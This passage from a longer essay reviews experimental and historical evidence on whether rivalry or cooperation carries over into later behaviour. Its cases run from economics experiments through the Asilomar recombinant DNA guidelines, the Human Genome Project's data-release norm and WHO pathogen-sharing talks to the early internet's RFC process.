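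The lottery had the same effect as the competition even though nobody in it could beat anyone, so the effect does not depend on trying to win. Worry about having lost cannot fully explain it either, because people who knew they had won still gave only 44 cents, against 42 for those who knew they had lost. In both the lottery and the competition, some people earned far more than others and each person belonged to a group whose members might compare themselves with one another, so these features may help explain the effect.

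In a follow-up with 1,605 new participants, everyone earned a piece rate for unscrambling sentences. People whose sentences included words such as "rivalry" and "tournament" later gave about seven cents less than people with neutral sentences. Others had neutral sentences but read in the instructions that they would be in a group of four throughout the study, and they gave about eight cents less. Combining the competitive words with the mention of a group had no greater effect than either alone. Buser and Dreber think both may bring competitive norms to mind. That is plausible, but if one sentence about belonging to a group reduces giving as much as a real contest does, the effect may be a passing change of mood or attention rather than the lasting habit that a long rivalry might produce.

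If unequal results are the cause, a race between states could damage later cooperation by leaving one far ahead, even if racing itself did no harm. A gap that opened without a race, because one country was richer, should then do the same damage.

An experiment in Ghana gives some support to this idea. In *Competition and prosociality*, Grosch, Ibañez and Viceisza (2022) worked with 619 employees of a banana producer and analysed the results for 539. They paired participants anonymously and had each person assemble ballpoint pens for eight minutes. Participants earned either a high or a low amount, which was 15 or 5 Ghanaian cedi for some pairs and 12 or 8 for others. In the competitive scheme, the partner who made more working pens earned the high amount. In the comparison scheme, anyone who made at least 40 earned it, so both partners could. A third scheme assigned the high amount at random.

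Participants all did the same work for the same firm. Before and after the task, they could contribute to a pool shared with their partner, and they chose how to divide money with that partner. The researchers used the division choices to calculate an angle that measures concern for the other person. It averaged 22 degrees at the start. Compared with the scheme with the 40-pen target, competition with the wide pay gap lowered contributions by 5.6% and the angle by 4.2 degrees. Competition with the narrow gap had no detectable effect on either.

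With the wide gap, random pay affected contributions about as much as competition did, but competition reduced concern for the partner more. Inequality may therefore explain part of the change in behavior, with rivalry also changing attitudes. Winners accounted for part of the effect of competition, perhaps because beating someone made them feel entitled to more. If this carried over to a nuclear race, the leader would be at least as likely to resist sharing as the state that had fallen behind.

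Workers in Ghana kept the same partner throughout, whereas Buser and Dreber gave people new partners. A worker in Ghana who contributed less may simply have resented the person who had just won. That makes the Ghanaian result weaker evidence of a general competitive habit, but the experiment more closely resembles negotiations between two governments that have been racing each other.

### When people adapt to the new incentives

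Other experiments have found that people drop old behaviour almost at once. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, studied 140 students in 14 groups of ten. In each round, a student met a random member of the group. If both cooperated, each earned 20 cents, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one cooperated, that student earned nothing and the other earned *T* cents. When *T* was 25 or 30, the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and when it was 10 or 15, it was a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is everyone's best outcome. The experimenters changed *T* after about thirty rounds and changed it back after about thirty more. Each round had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another in the same sequence, which in theory was enough to sustain cooperation even in the dilemma.

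| Order of games, with *T* in brackets | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), dilemma (30) | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag hunt (10), dilemma (30), stag hunt (10) | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), dilemma (25) | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| Stag hunt (15), dilemma (25), stag hunt (15) | 68% | 5% | 67% |

The percentages are average rates of cooperation. People who had almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma began to cooperate as soon as it became a stag hunt, and people who had almost always cooperated stopped when the temptation to defect rose. On average, neither good nor bad experience carried over between the games.

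The two exceptions were groups that kept defecting. One cooperated in only 4% of choices in the first dilemma and 9% in the stag hunt, where the three other groups with the same sequence reached between 78% and 91%. The other began with a stag hunt, mostly failed to cooperate, and kept failing through both changes. Both groups played the stag hunt in which *T* was 15. In that game, cooperating is worthwhile only for someone who believes the partner will cooperate with a probability of at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 when *T* is 10. The first group's members entered the stag hunt expecting only 37% of the others to cooperate. A history of defection can thus persist when cooperation requires a lot of confidence in the partner, even though the same history is harmless when less confidence is needed. Two groups are too few to show how often this happens.

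These results do not necessarily contradict those of Peysakhovich and Rand. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants made one decision in each new game without learning what anyone else had done, so they could not discover that an old habit no longer suited the situation. Duffy and Fehr gave people around thirty rounds with feedback, and showed the new payoffs in a different colour. Habits may carry over most strongly to the first move and weaken with experience. Two other studies that Peysakhovich and Rand discuss found this pattern. When experimenters changed a game so that cooperation could no longer last, people cooperated most in their first decision, and the rate soon fell to almost nothing.

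Competing may also have no effect on cooperation when people do both at the same time. Savikhin and Sheremeta (2013), in *Simultaneous Decision-Making in Competitive and Cooperative Environments*, had students bid for a prize, contribute to a common pool, or do both side by side. In the contest, each player's chance of winning equalled their share of all the bids, so high bids mostly wasted money. Contributions to the pool started at about 36 units out of 80 and fell to about 12, whether or not the students were also bidding against each other. However, cooperation in the pool seemed to moderate rivalry in the contest. In the last five of the twenty periods, students doing both activities bid an average of 24.4 units, compared with 33.7 for those who only had the contest.

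The experiment had only ten groups in each condition, so it could reliably detect only very large differences in contributions and could easily have missed a drop as modest as the one Buser and Dreber found. It also tested competition and cooperation at the same time, whereas in a race followed by negotiations the competition comes first. Even for simultaneous play, the evidence is mixed. Buser and Dreber cite an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan in which trading in a competitive market did lower contributions to a shared project.

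### Repairing a bad start

Even when an early failure persists, a temporary change in incentives may be enough to end it. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied groups whose output depended on the member who worked least. The rewards for working hard together were low at first, and most groups settled into low effort. Raising the rewards improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once groups had reached a higher level of effort, cutting the rewards again had little effect.

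An invented example shows why the gain can outlast the reward. Four people each decide whether to work an extra hour, which costs 5. Each worker earns 6 if all four work and nothing otherwise. Working is therefore worth the risk only if there is at least a 5/6 chance that the other three will work, and a chance that high is unlikely after a run of failures. If the reward rises to 10, a chance of 1/2 is enough, so more people try it. After they have watched one another work for a while, each may be 95% sure that the other three will work. The reward can then return to 6, and working is still the better choice.

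Peysakhovich and Rand cite this experiment to argue that even short-lived carry-over can have lasting consequences, because it may push people towards one stable outcome rather than another. By the same argument, if former rivals have failed to cooperate mainly because each doubts the other, a temporary subsidy or a shared alarm could start cooperation that continues after the subsidy or alarm has ended. Neither would help where each side still gains by cheating. The groups that Brandts and Cooper studied did not have this problem, because nobody could profit by working less once everyone else was working hard.

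Successful coordination can also carry over into a harder game, at least for a while. In an experiment by Knez and Camerer, which Duffy and Fehr summarise, groups that had coordinated well went on to cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Duffy and Fehr found no such effect in their own dilemmas, which had no known end. The two designs differ in several respects, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

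### Rivalry that unites a group

Competition between groups often has a different effect from competition between individuals. In *Between-Group Competition and Human Cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2009) had groups compete in a public goods game and found that people contributed more to their own group. Participants also reported more anger at members who gave little, and more guilt when they gave little themselves. A group with many free riders is likely to lose to one with few, so members have an incentive to contribute.

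Some of this cooperation may spread beyond the contest. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Prosociality*, combined a laboratory experiment with survey data. They found that people became more trusting when they moved to industries with more competition between firms, and when competition increased in their US state. Their explanation is that firms under pressure from rivals need their employees to work well together. The survey evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence, because people who change industries may also be changing in other ways.

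Loyalty to one's own side can harm outsiders. Buser and Dreber cite a field experiment in the Swiss army where competition between platoons made soldiers more likely to punish members of the other platoon for no good reason. An arms race could likewise teach the scientists and officials of one bloc to work together while making them harsher towards the other bloc. The gain in cooperation would extend to former rivals only if both sides came to see themselves as one group, for instance because both feared the spread of the weapon to new states.

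### How an earlier institution changes a later one

The experiments compare what people do under a new set of rules after different histories. Bednar, Jones-Rooy and Page (2015) built a model of institutions on the same idea in *Choosing a Future Based on the Past*. The model treats each institution as a game and introduces the games one after another. When a new game arrives, people begin with behaviour they learned in earlier games and then adapt, rather than working out the best strategy from scratch. The same rules can therefore work well in one place and badly in another, depending on what came before.

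The stag hunt from the first section can illustrate this. Hunting stag is the better choice there only if more than 3/4 of possible partners do the same. Suppose that two towns adopt this game with identical rules. In one, an earlier institution rewarded cooperation, and 80% of people start by hunting stag. They earn 3.2 on average, against 3 for the hare hunters, who gradually switch until everyone hunts stag. In the other town, an earlier institution rewarded self-protection, and only 40% start by hunting stag. They earn 1.6 on average and soon switch, so everyone ends up hunting hare.

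If hunting hare yields only 1 while a shared stag still yields 4, stag is the better choice once more than 1/4 of the others hunt it, and both towns end up cooperating. The town with the worse history can reach the same result, but it needs stronger incentives. If the new game is instead a prisoner's dilemma that each pair plays only once, people in both towns learn to defect, and the history again makes no difference in the end.

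Carry-over therefore has a lasting effect only if the new situation has more than one stable outcome and the starting point lies near the boundary between them. Most of Duffy and Fehr's results fit this. Nearly everyone moved towards defection in the dilemma, everyone moved towards cooperation in the easy stag hunt, and the two groups in which defection persisted were both playing the stag hunt that required more confidence. For international agreements, this means a history of rivalry could prevent a treaty that each government would keep as long as the others did, but better habits would not save a treaty if each government would cheat whatever the others did.

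In the model, the order of institutions also matters. A government that wants two agreements with a former rival might begin with the one that both sides have strong reasons to keep, so that officials are used to complying when they reach the harder one. The 1963 hotline came before the 1972 treaties, which is consistent with this advice. But governments may sign easy agreements first simply because they are easy, so the sequence alone is not evidence that the first agreement helped the second.

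The assumption that people borrow behaviour from other games has some experimental support. Bednar, Page and colleagues had people play two simple games at the same time. As Buser and Dreber describe the results, games where behaviour was settled influenced games where it varied more. If this applies to organisations, officials would carry old habits mostly into new areas where nobody yet knows what to do, such as early talks about a new technology.

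### From minutes to decades

Peysakhovich and Rand exposed people to cooperation or defection for less than twenty minutes, and half of the participants in Buser and Dreber's main experiment finished within seven minutes. These results show that a history of cooperation or competition can change later behaviour even when interests are the same, contrary to the view that only present interests matter. The experiments do not measure the size of the effect for governments. Peysakhovich and Rand describe their study as a proof of concept, and they did not vary how long people spent in each environment, so any claim about the effect of forty years of rivalry would be a guess.

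The speed at which habits faded in the laboratory is also hard to translate into years. Participants lost their old habits after a number of rounds, each lasting seconds, in which they acted and saw the result. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded only a handful of major arms agreements during the Cold War, and secrecy often hid a policy's results from the people who had chosen it. If habits fade with experience rather than time, one that lasts ten rounds in the laboratory could last a generation in diplomacy. But officials study and argue about each decision far more than a student playing for a few dollars does, and the puzzle results suggest that deliberation weakens carry-over.

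Organisations can preserve habits that their members would lose. An air force can promote officers who share its commander's views, train recruits in its existing war plans and keep those plans after the commander retires. A new government can also replace a whole negotiating team in a week, whereas participants in the experiments kept their memories. None of the experiments had people found organisations, hire successors or write rules for them. None compared the same exposure early and late in an organisation's life either, so they did not test for a sensitive period. They therefore provide evidence about carry-over but very little about imprinting.

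Some historical evidence covers longer periods. Peysakhovich and Rand cite research by Nunn and Wantchekon, who found that Africans whose ancestors came from areas hit harder by the slave trade are less trusting today. Mistrust can evidently last for many generations. But people in those areas suffered kidnapping and violence, often by neighbours, a far greater shock than a race over a technology. Families can also pass on mistrust in ways that government departments cannot.

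Governments also usually have to cooperate with the same rival they competed against. In the clearest experiments, people met new partners who had done nothing to them, so any remaining effect had to come from the participants themselves. Soviet officials who distrusted American offers in 1946 had watched the United States hide the bomb from them and then use it, so their distrust was a judgement about a particular country and may have been reasonable. Historical evidence that habits carry over would have to come from cases where the old grounds for distrust did not apply, such as an agency treating a friendly country, or a harmless field of research, the way it had learned to treat its main opponent.

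## Norms among competing scientists: recombinant DNA and the human genome

Competing scientists meet at conferences, review each other's papers and hire each other's students. They also depend on the same few funders and journals, which can punish those who break the rules, whereas no higher authority could punish the American or Soviet government. If norms formed among competitors can last anywhere, they should last among scientists. In 1974 molecular biologists postponed experiments that several of them wanted to be the first to do, and in 1996 genome laboratories agreed to publish their data every day.

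### How a norm can hold among rivals

A laboratory that keeps to a shared restriction may lose a discovery to one that ignores it. Suppose that doing a forbidden experiment first is worth 10 to a laboratory, and that its funder would cancel a grant worth 50 if it found out. The experiment is worth the risk only if the chance of being caught is below 1/5. Academic scientists usually face a much higher chance than that, because they earn credit by publishing and a paper has to describe the experiment, so they can't hide the breach without losing the credit. Journals can strengthen the deterrent by refusing such papers. A company can cheat more easily, since it can sell a product without revealing every step that led to it.

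Fear of outside regulation gives scientists only a weak reason to restrain themselves but a strong reason to watch one another. Suppose that each of 100 laboratories would lose 20 units under a restrictive law, and that one breach raises the chance of such a law by 10 percentage points but brings the laboratory that commits it a discovery worth 10 units. That laboratory expects to lose only 2 units through the law, so the fear doesn't stop it. The other 99 laboratories together expect to lose 198 units.

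Neither mechanism requires anyone to think the restriction is right. We have to look at people the funder cannot reach to tell a norm from a rule that lasts because the funder enforces it. If those people comply anyway, and object when others don't, they probably share a norm. Firms offer an imperfect test, because their investors and neighbours may demand the same precautions for other reasons.

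### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. The history *A Controversy On Tape* recounts how participants at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to make their worries about it public. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique for cloning genes, so some of the people asking for a delay were well placed to get results first.

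The pause lasted about seven months. Its organisers then held an international meeting at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, describe. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels:

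| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that ordinarily do not | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria weakened so that they multiply poorly elsewhere |
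| High | Work that could create a severe danger to health or the environment | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

They also agreed to put off three kinds of experiment altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Competing laboratories accepted delay and expense on many other experiments, and those without suitable rooms were affected most. To offset this a little, the participants agreed that whoever developed safer bacteria would give them to all interested researchers, which removed one possible advantage over rivals.

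The agreement was easier to accept because it was provisional. Standards were to be strictest at the start, and according to the statement, many of the hazards might prove less serious than people feared.

### Weapons, commerce and ethics

The statement covers accidents but not deliberate misuse, although the Biological Weapons Convention was already open for signature. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that Matthew Meselson, a leading molecular biologist and an expert on biological warfare, did not attend. Berg seems to have chosen most of the delegates. Meselson's absence left the meeting without the person best able to raise deliberate misuse, though it doesn't prove that the organisers avoided the subject.

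The participants mentioned industry only as a source of problems "in the longer term". Yet Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that Americans had also already been debating the ethics of altering human beings since the 1960s, and that much of the public saw recombinant DNA as the arrival of what that debate had predicted.

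With a narrow agenda, rivals who disagreed about patents or the future of humanity could still agree on containment measures such as gloves and airlocks. They could also claim more expertise on containment than politicians had. But the agenda left out people with a stake in the decisions. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

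### From a norm to a condition of funding

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar discussions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned at a public hearing on the draft that people might think the scientists who drafted the rules had a vested interest in them. Other critics pointed out that the guidelines would not bind research without government funding.

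Any institution that takes NIH money has had to follow the guidelines ever since. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the outcome a remarkable success. They think the early fears were greatly overstated, and they describe how the NIH loosened parts of the guidelines with experience while extending them to other areas, such as synthetic DNA. The loosening might also have happened partly because competing scientists wanted to work faster, since the people who judged the risks gained from judging them to be low. But the organisers had promised in 1975 to revise the rules as knowledge improved, and self-interest alone would not explain the additions.

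Scientists also followed similar rules outside the NIH's reach. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, say the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key part in the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. This suggests that the profession shared a norm, although European governments and funders soon had their own rules.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed how strongly scientists preferred their own rules to anyone else's. In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work and appointed a board of residents to study it. The council then required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines and banned the most dangerous class of experiments. David Baltimore, an organiser of both the earlier pause and the Asilomar meeting,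 complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now" (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). He had accepted the earlier delay, which his competitors shared, but the new one applied only in Cambridge.

### What changed when firms arrived

Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA, so companies without NIH grants had no federal duty to follow the guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall say that companies complied voluntarily, which would be good evidence of a norm. Scheffler's history of the Boston area makes the evidence look weaker, because firms there also faced pressure from city councils, landlords and investors.

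Some companies tried to avoid local rules. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of the company Biogen, worried that the Cambridge rules would delay his laboratory, so he took important cloning experiments to the British biological warfare laboratories at Porton Down.

But Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers reasoned that Cambridge had already fought over recombinant DNA, while neighbouring cities might still ban the work. By then the city's committee was barely active, and the city had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules in a 1978 ordinance. Biogen negotiated to revive them. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and objected only to a full public review of its permit every year,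 which could have closed a plant after the company had spent millions on it. Genetics Institute, another new company, tried Somerville and then Boston, faced angry residents in both, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024 the Boston area had ninety local regulations on recombinant DNA.

The precautions had therefore gained new supporters. Companies wanted predictable rules and protection against sudden public alarm, and cities wanted jobs and taxes. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who had led the campaign against Harvard's laboratory, privately told the head of Genetics Institute before a hearing that he would "roast" him but wanted the company in the city. The precautions scientists had designed for their own laboratories survived in industry largely because they also suited companies and cities, which had different aims.

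Local control also filled one of the gaps left at Asilomar. The NIH guidelines had concentrated on academic research, which rarely uses cultures larger than 10 litres, but by Scheffler's account commercial uses soon made up at least 95% of recombinant DNA work. Cambridge's revised ordinance of 1981 included a separate procedure for large-scale production. Residents asked about sewers and waste, which had hardly interested the scientists at Asilomar. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to take water samples from the drains outside.

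### Mirror life and the habit of self-regulation

Biologists still raise alarms about their own research. The most recent large example concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Natural proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. They argued that nobody should make such bacteria without strong new evidence of safety, and asked funders not to support attempts.

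Like the 1974 appeal, this one relies on funders and on leading researchers who give up a goal. But it set a presumption against ever doing the work, whereas the 1974 group asked for a delay. It also covered more of the possible harms. The signatories included ecologists and immunologists as well as people who build cells, and they considered deliberate misuse. Weapons, which had been left out earlier, were also a subject at the February 2025 meeting that marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary.

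The appeal against making mirror bacteria still depends on funders, so a rich private laboratory could ignore it. Critics of the NIH guidelines made the same point about those rules in 1976. Mirror life is also a mild test of restraint among rivals, because the signatories thought that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and nobody had to abandon a result that was almost ready. Researchers have already begun to disagree about nearer steps, such as building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ruling out such steps could hinder scientists who want to make mirror molecules as drugs, which the body would break down slowly.

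### Daily release and the race for the genome

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Scientists normally keep data private until they have published from it, so each laboratory gave its competitors a chance to make discoveries from its data.

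The rule had all the supports that help a norm hold among rivals. Anyone could check on the website whether a laboratory was keeping up. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010), an economist's study of the race, reports that a laboratory that held data back could expect this to count against it when it next applied for a grant. The participants also faced a common outside threat. Their stated aim was to encourage research, but Williams cites the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg's view that they also wanted to discourage gene patents.

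In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his backers formed a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project brought its target forward to 2003. It also gave up its plan to release only near-perfect sequence and decided to produce a rough draft first, so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. Celera's entry made the public laboratories release more data sooner, but it did not cause the 24-hour rule, which was already two years old.

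Rivalry strengthened this norm because sharing was also a way to compete. Celera could not charge for genes that the public laboratories had released. Releasing the data also helped Celera, which could use it, but secrecy would not have helped the public laboratories keep genes free of private control. By contrast, biologists who postponed experiments in 1974 gained no advantage over rivals who went ahead. The genome case also resembles the finding from laboratory experiments that people contribute more to their own group when it competes with another.

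On 26 June 2000 leaders of both efforts joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that each effort had completed a draft. The ceremony ended their public quarrel, but each side kept its own rules. Talks about pooling data had broken down earlier that year, and the two sides published separately in *Nature* and *Science* in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003.

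### Williams's comparison of genes

Celera's withdrawal provided an unusually good test of whether a restriction adopted during a race has effects after it ends. From 2001, Celera used contracts to protect the genes that it had sequenced but the public project had not. Academics could view the data for free for non-commercial research but could not share it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. The protection on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, which everyone knew would happen by 2003.

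Williams identified 1,682 such genes, about 6% of the 27,882 then known, and compared them with 2,851 others first sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

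These raw differences exaggerate the effect. The public project had targeted genes of known medical interest first, so Celera's genes may have been less promising. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in publications fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, although the gap in tentative links hardly changed. She estimates the overall reduction in later research and products at 20 to 30%.

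She then compared each gene before and after Celera's protection ended. Afterward, a gene had about 0.11 more publications a year, compared with an average of 0.24 publications a year for all genes. The gene's inherent promise cannot explain the increase, because that promise stayed the same.

Her last comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict the year it was resequenced. Publications on the later group soon caught up, but knowledge about it did not. Each year, the later group had about as many tentative links as the earlier group had had the year before. One extra year of protection seems to have set research back by a year, and the gap was still visible at the end of the decade.

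The work may have stalled because a company had to reveal its idea to Celera to get a licence, and Celera might then have developed the idea itself. Academics were wary too, and one scientist was unsure whether she could legally show the data to her graduate students. Williams also cites a study by Fiona Murray and colleagues of genetically engineered mice, in which removing a company's restrictions raised citations to the affected research by 20 to 40%.

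Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller. The comparison also does not show that Celera did harm overall, because its entry may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. But it isolates the effect of a restriction better than any diplomatic history can, since the same scientists were free to study both sets of genes. The gap in knowledge persisted, but scientists' behaviour adapted within about a year, much as students in the laboratory changed their play when the payoffs changed.

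### Who still shares

The norm of releasing sequence data daily lasted after the race ended. In January 2003, after Celera had left sequencing, funders and scientists met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and extended rapid release to other large projects that produce data for everyone. They also asked users to let the producers publish the first full analysis. Funders strongly supported the norm, so it is hard to say how much of it would survive without them. It has lasted best where the public pays for data that many laboratories need, and where contributors can also use the data.

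Countries that share dangerous viruses often risk going without the vaccines made from them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that receive influenza samples promise vaccines or other benefits in return. The framework covered only influenza, and when covid-19 came, rich countries again bought most of the early vaccines.

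On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the first of its kind. The Assembly's members postponed the hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to a WHO statement carried in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

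The main dispute is whether users of genetic sequences must identify themselves. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access. This is close to the Bermuda practice of putting data on an open website. Developing countries reply that nobody can claim vaccines from a company that downloaded a sequence without giving its name or signing a contract. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports an African proposal under which states or regions would keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would need one contract with them for access and another with WHO for benefits. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said they did not want to depend on charity.

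The eighth round of talks, in September 2026, did not settle basic questions, including which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Still, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, found delegates calm and their positions converging. After the ninth round ended on 13 November, Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported progress on both access and benefits, with three more sessions planned for January to March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 Assembly as the new target, two years after the agreement.

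Present interests explain most of this disagreement. A country with vaccine factories gains from open sequences in any outbreak, while a country without them gives up its main leverage by sharing. Past experience probably makes the poorer countries less willing to accept promises without contracts, but they would have reason to want contracts anyway. The genome laboratories could release everything at once because each could use what the others released. A government that shares a virus can't be sure of benefiting unless the annex gives it a claim on the vaccine.

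## How institutions change after their founding, tested on the internet

The rule that genome laboratories release their data daily outlasted the race for the genome and kept its purpose. Other institutions keep their name and many of their rules but come to do something quite different. In 1900 the founders of the Labour Party wanted to abolish the House of Lords, a chamber of mostly hereditary aristocrats. Over the next hundred years, governments instead cut its powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. By 2006 it was helping to defend civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen use this history in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* to argue that small changes can add up to a transformation.

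If institutions can change substantially after their founding, then an institution that survives from a technology's early years doesn't show that those years still matter. The internet is a useful test because events happened in the opposite order from the nuclear case. Its builders mostly cooperated, using public money, and companies and governments began to compete over it later.

### Four forms of gradual change

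Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four forms of change, following earlier work by Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck. The first is replacement, which they call displacement.

| Form | What happens | Example from Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | New rules take over from old ones, at once or gradually | Markets in China and Cuba draw people away from state-run arrangements |
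| Layering | People add new rules to old ones, or alongside them | A school system keeps its local schools but adds vouchers |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but new conditions alter their effect | Japan's ruling party left electoral districts alone as voters moved to the cities |
| Conversion | People put old rules to new uses | The YMCA, founded for a religious mission, became a community organisation |

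Drift is the easiest kind of change to miss because nobody appears to do anything. Suppose two districts each have 100,000 voters and one seat. If 50,000 voters move from the first district to the second, a vote in the first now counts three times as much as a vote in the second, although the electoral law hasn't changed.

The likely form of change depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block change, and on how much room the rules leave for interpretation. Strong defenders can usually prevent replacement and conversion, but they find it harder to stop others from adding rules, so layering is likely where the rules leave little room for interpretation, and drift where they leave a lot. If the defenders are weak, reformers can replace strict rules and convert loose ones.

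This theory weakens the claim that an institution's founding determines how it later develops. Mahoney and Thelen cite research suggesting that lock-in is rare, and they deny that institutions sustain themselves automatically. The people who benefit from a rule have to keep finding political support for it and keep winning arguments about what it means. Explanations based on critical junctures can miss this continuing effort because they concentrate on the moments when many outcomes are possible.

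Founders may still have a lasting influence, though sometimes not the one they intended. Mahoney and Thelen describe how President Franklin Roosevelt funded American pensions through workers' contributions, partly to stop populists from expanding the programme recklessly. Decades later, the same provision protected pensions from conservatives who wanted to cut them. Founders also help determine who can block change and how loosely a rule is worded, which affects the forms of change open to their successors.

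The four labels are flexible enough to fit almost any history after the fact. They explain something only if the strength of the defenders and the looseness of the rules, assessed before the change, predict its form.

### Students with a common paymaster

The internet grew out of the ARPANET. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ordered this network in 1968 to connect computers at four sites in the western United States. The government had set up ARPA in 1958 to compete with the Soviet Union after Sputnik, but the researchers ARPA paid were not competing with one another. Their immediate problem was that the four computers had different operating systems and even different byte sizes.

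ARPA had not specified what the computers should do with the connection, so a group of mostly graduate students started to work it out. One of them, Stephen Crocker, tells the story in Flanagan's *Fifty Years of RFCs*. He kept expecting someone senior to take over, but nobody did. In April 1969 he issued the first of a series of numbered notes, under the rules that anyone could say anything and nothing was official. He labelled the notes "Request for Comments" to avoid claiming authority the group didn't have. One participant's institution wanted to review his notes before he sent them out, as it did with publications. Crocker declared that the notes were not publications, which solved the problem.

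Anyone could write a note or obtain one for free. Crocker explains that nearly everyone involved had government funding, so there was little competition and no need to raise money by selling documents. Members of the early internet therefore gave up almost nothing by following a norm of openness. The genome laboratories' agreement was similar, since its members also shared a few funders and could all use what the others released.

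The engineers who write internet standards now work mainly through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in January 1986. Its best-known motto, "rough consensus and running code", comes from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist David Clark. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how rough consensus should work. If someone objects on technical grounds, the working group has to examine the objection and either change the design or give a reason for not changing it. The group's chair can then declare rough consensus without counting votes, even if the objector is still unhappy. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against a proposal.

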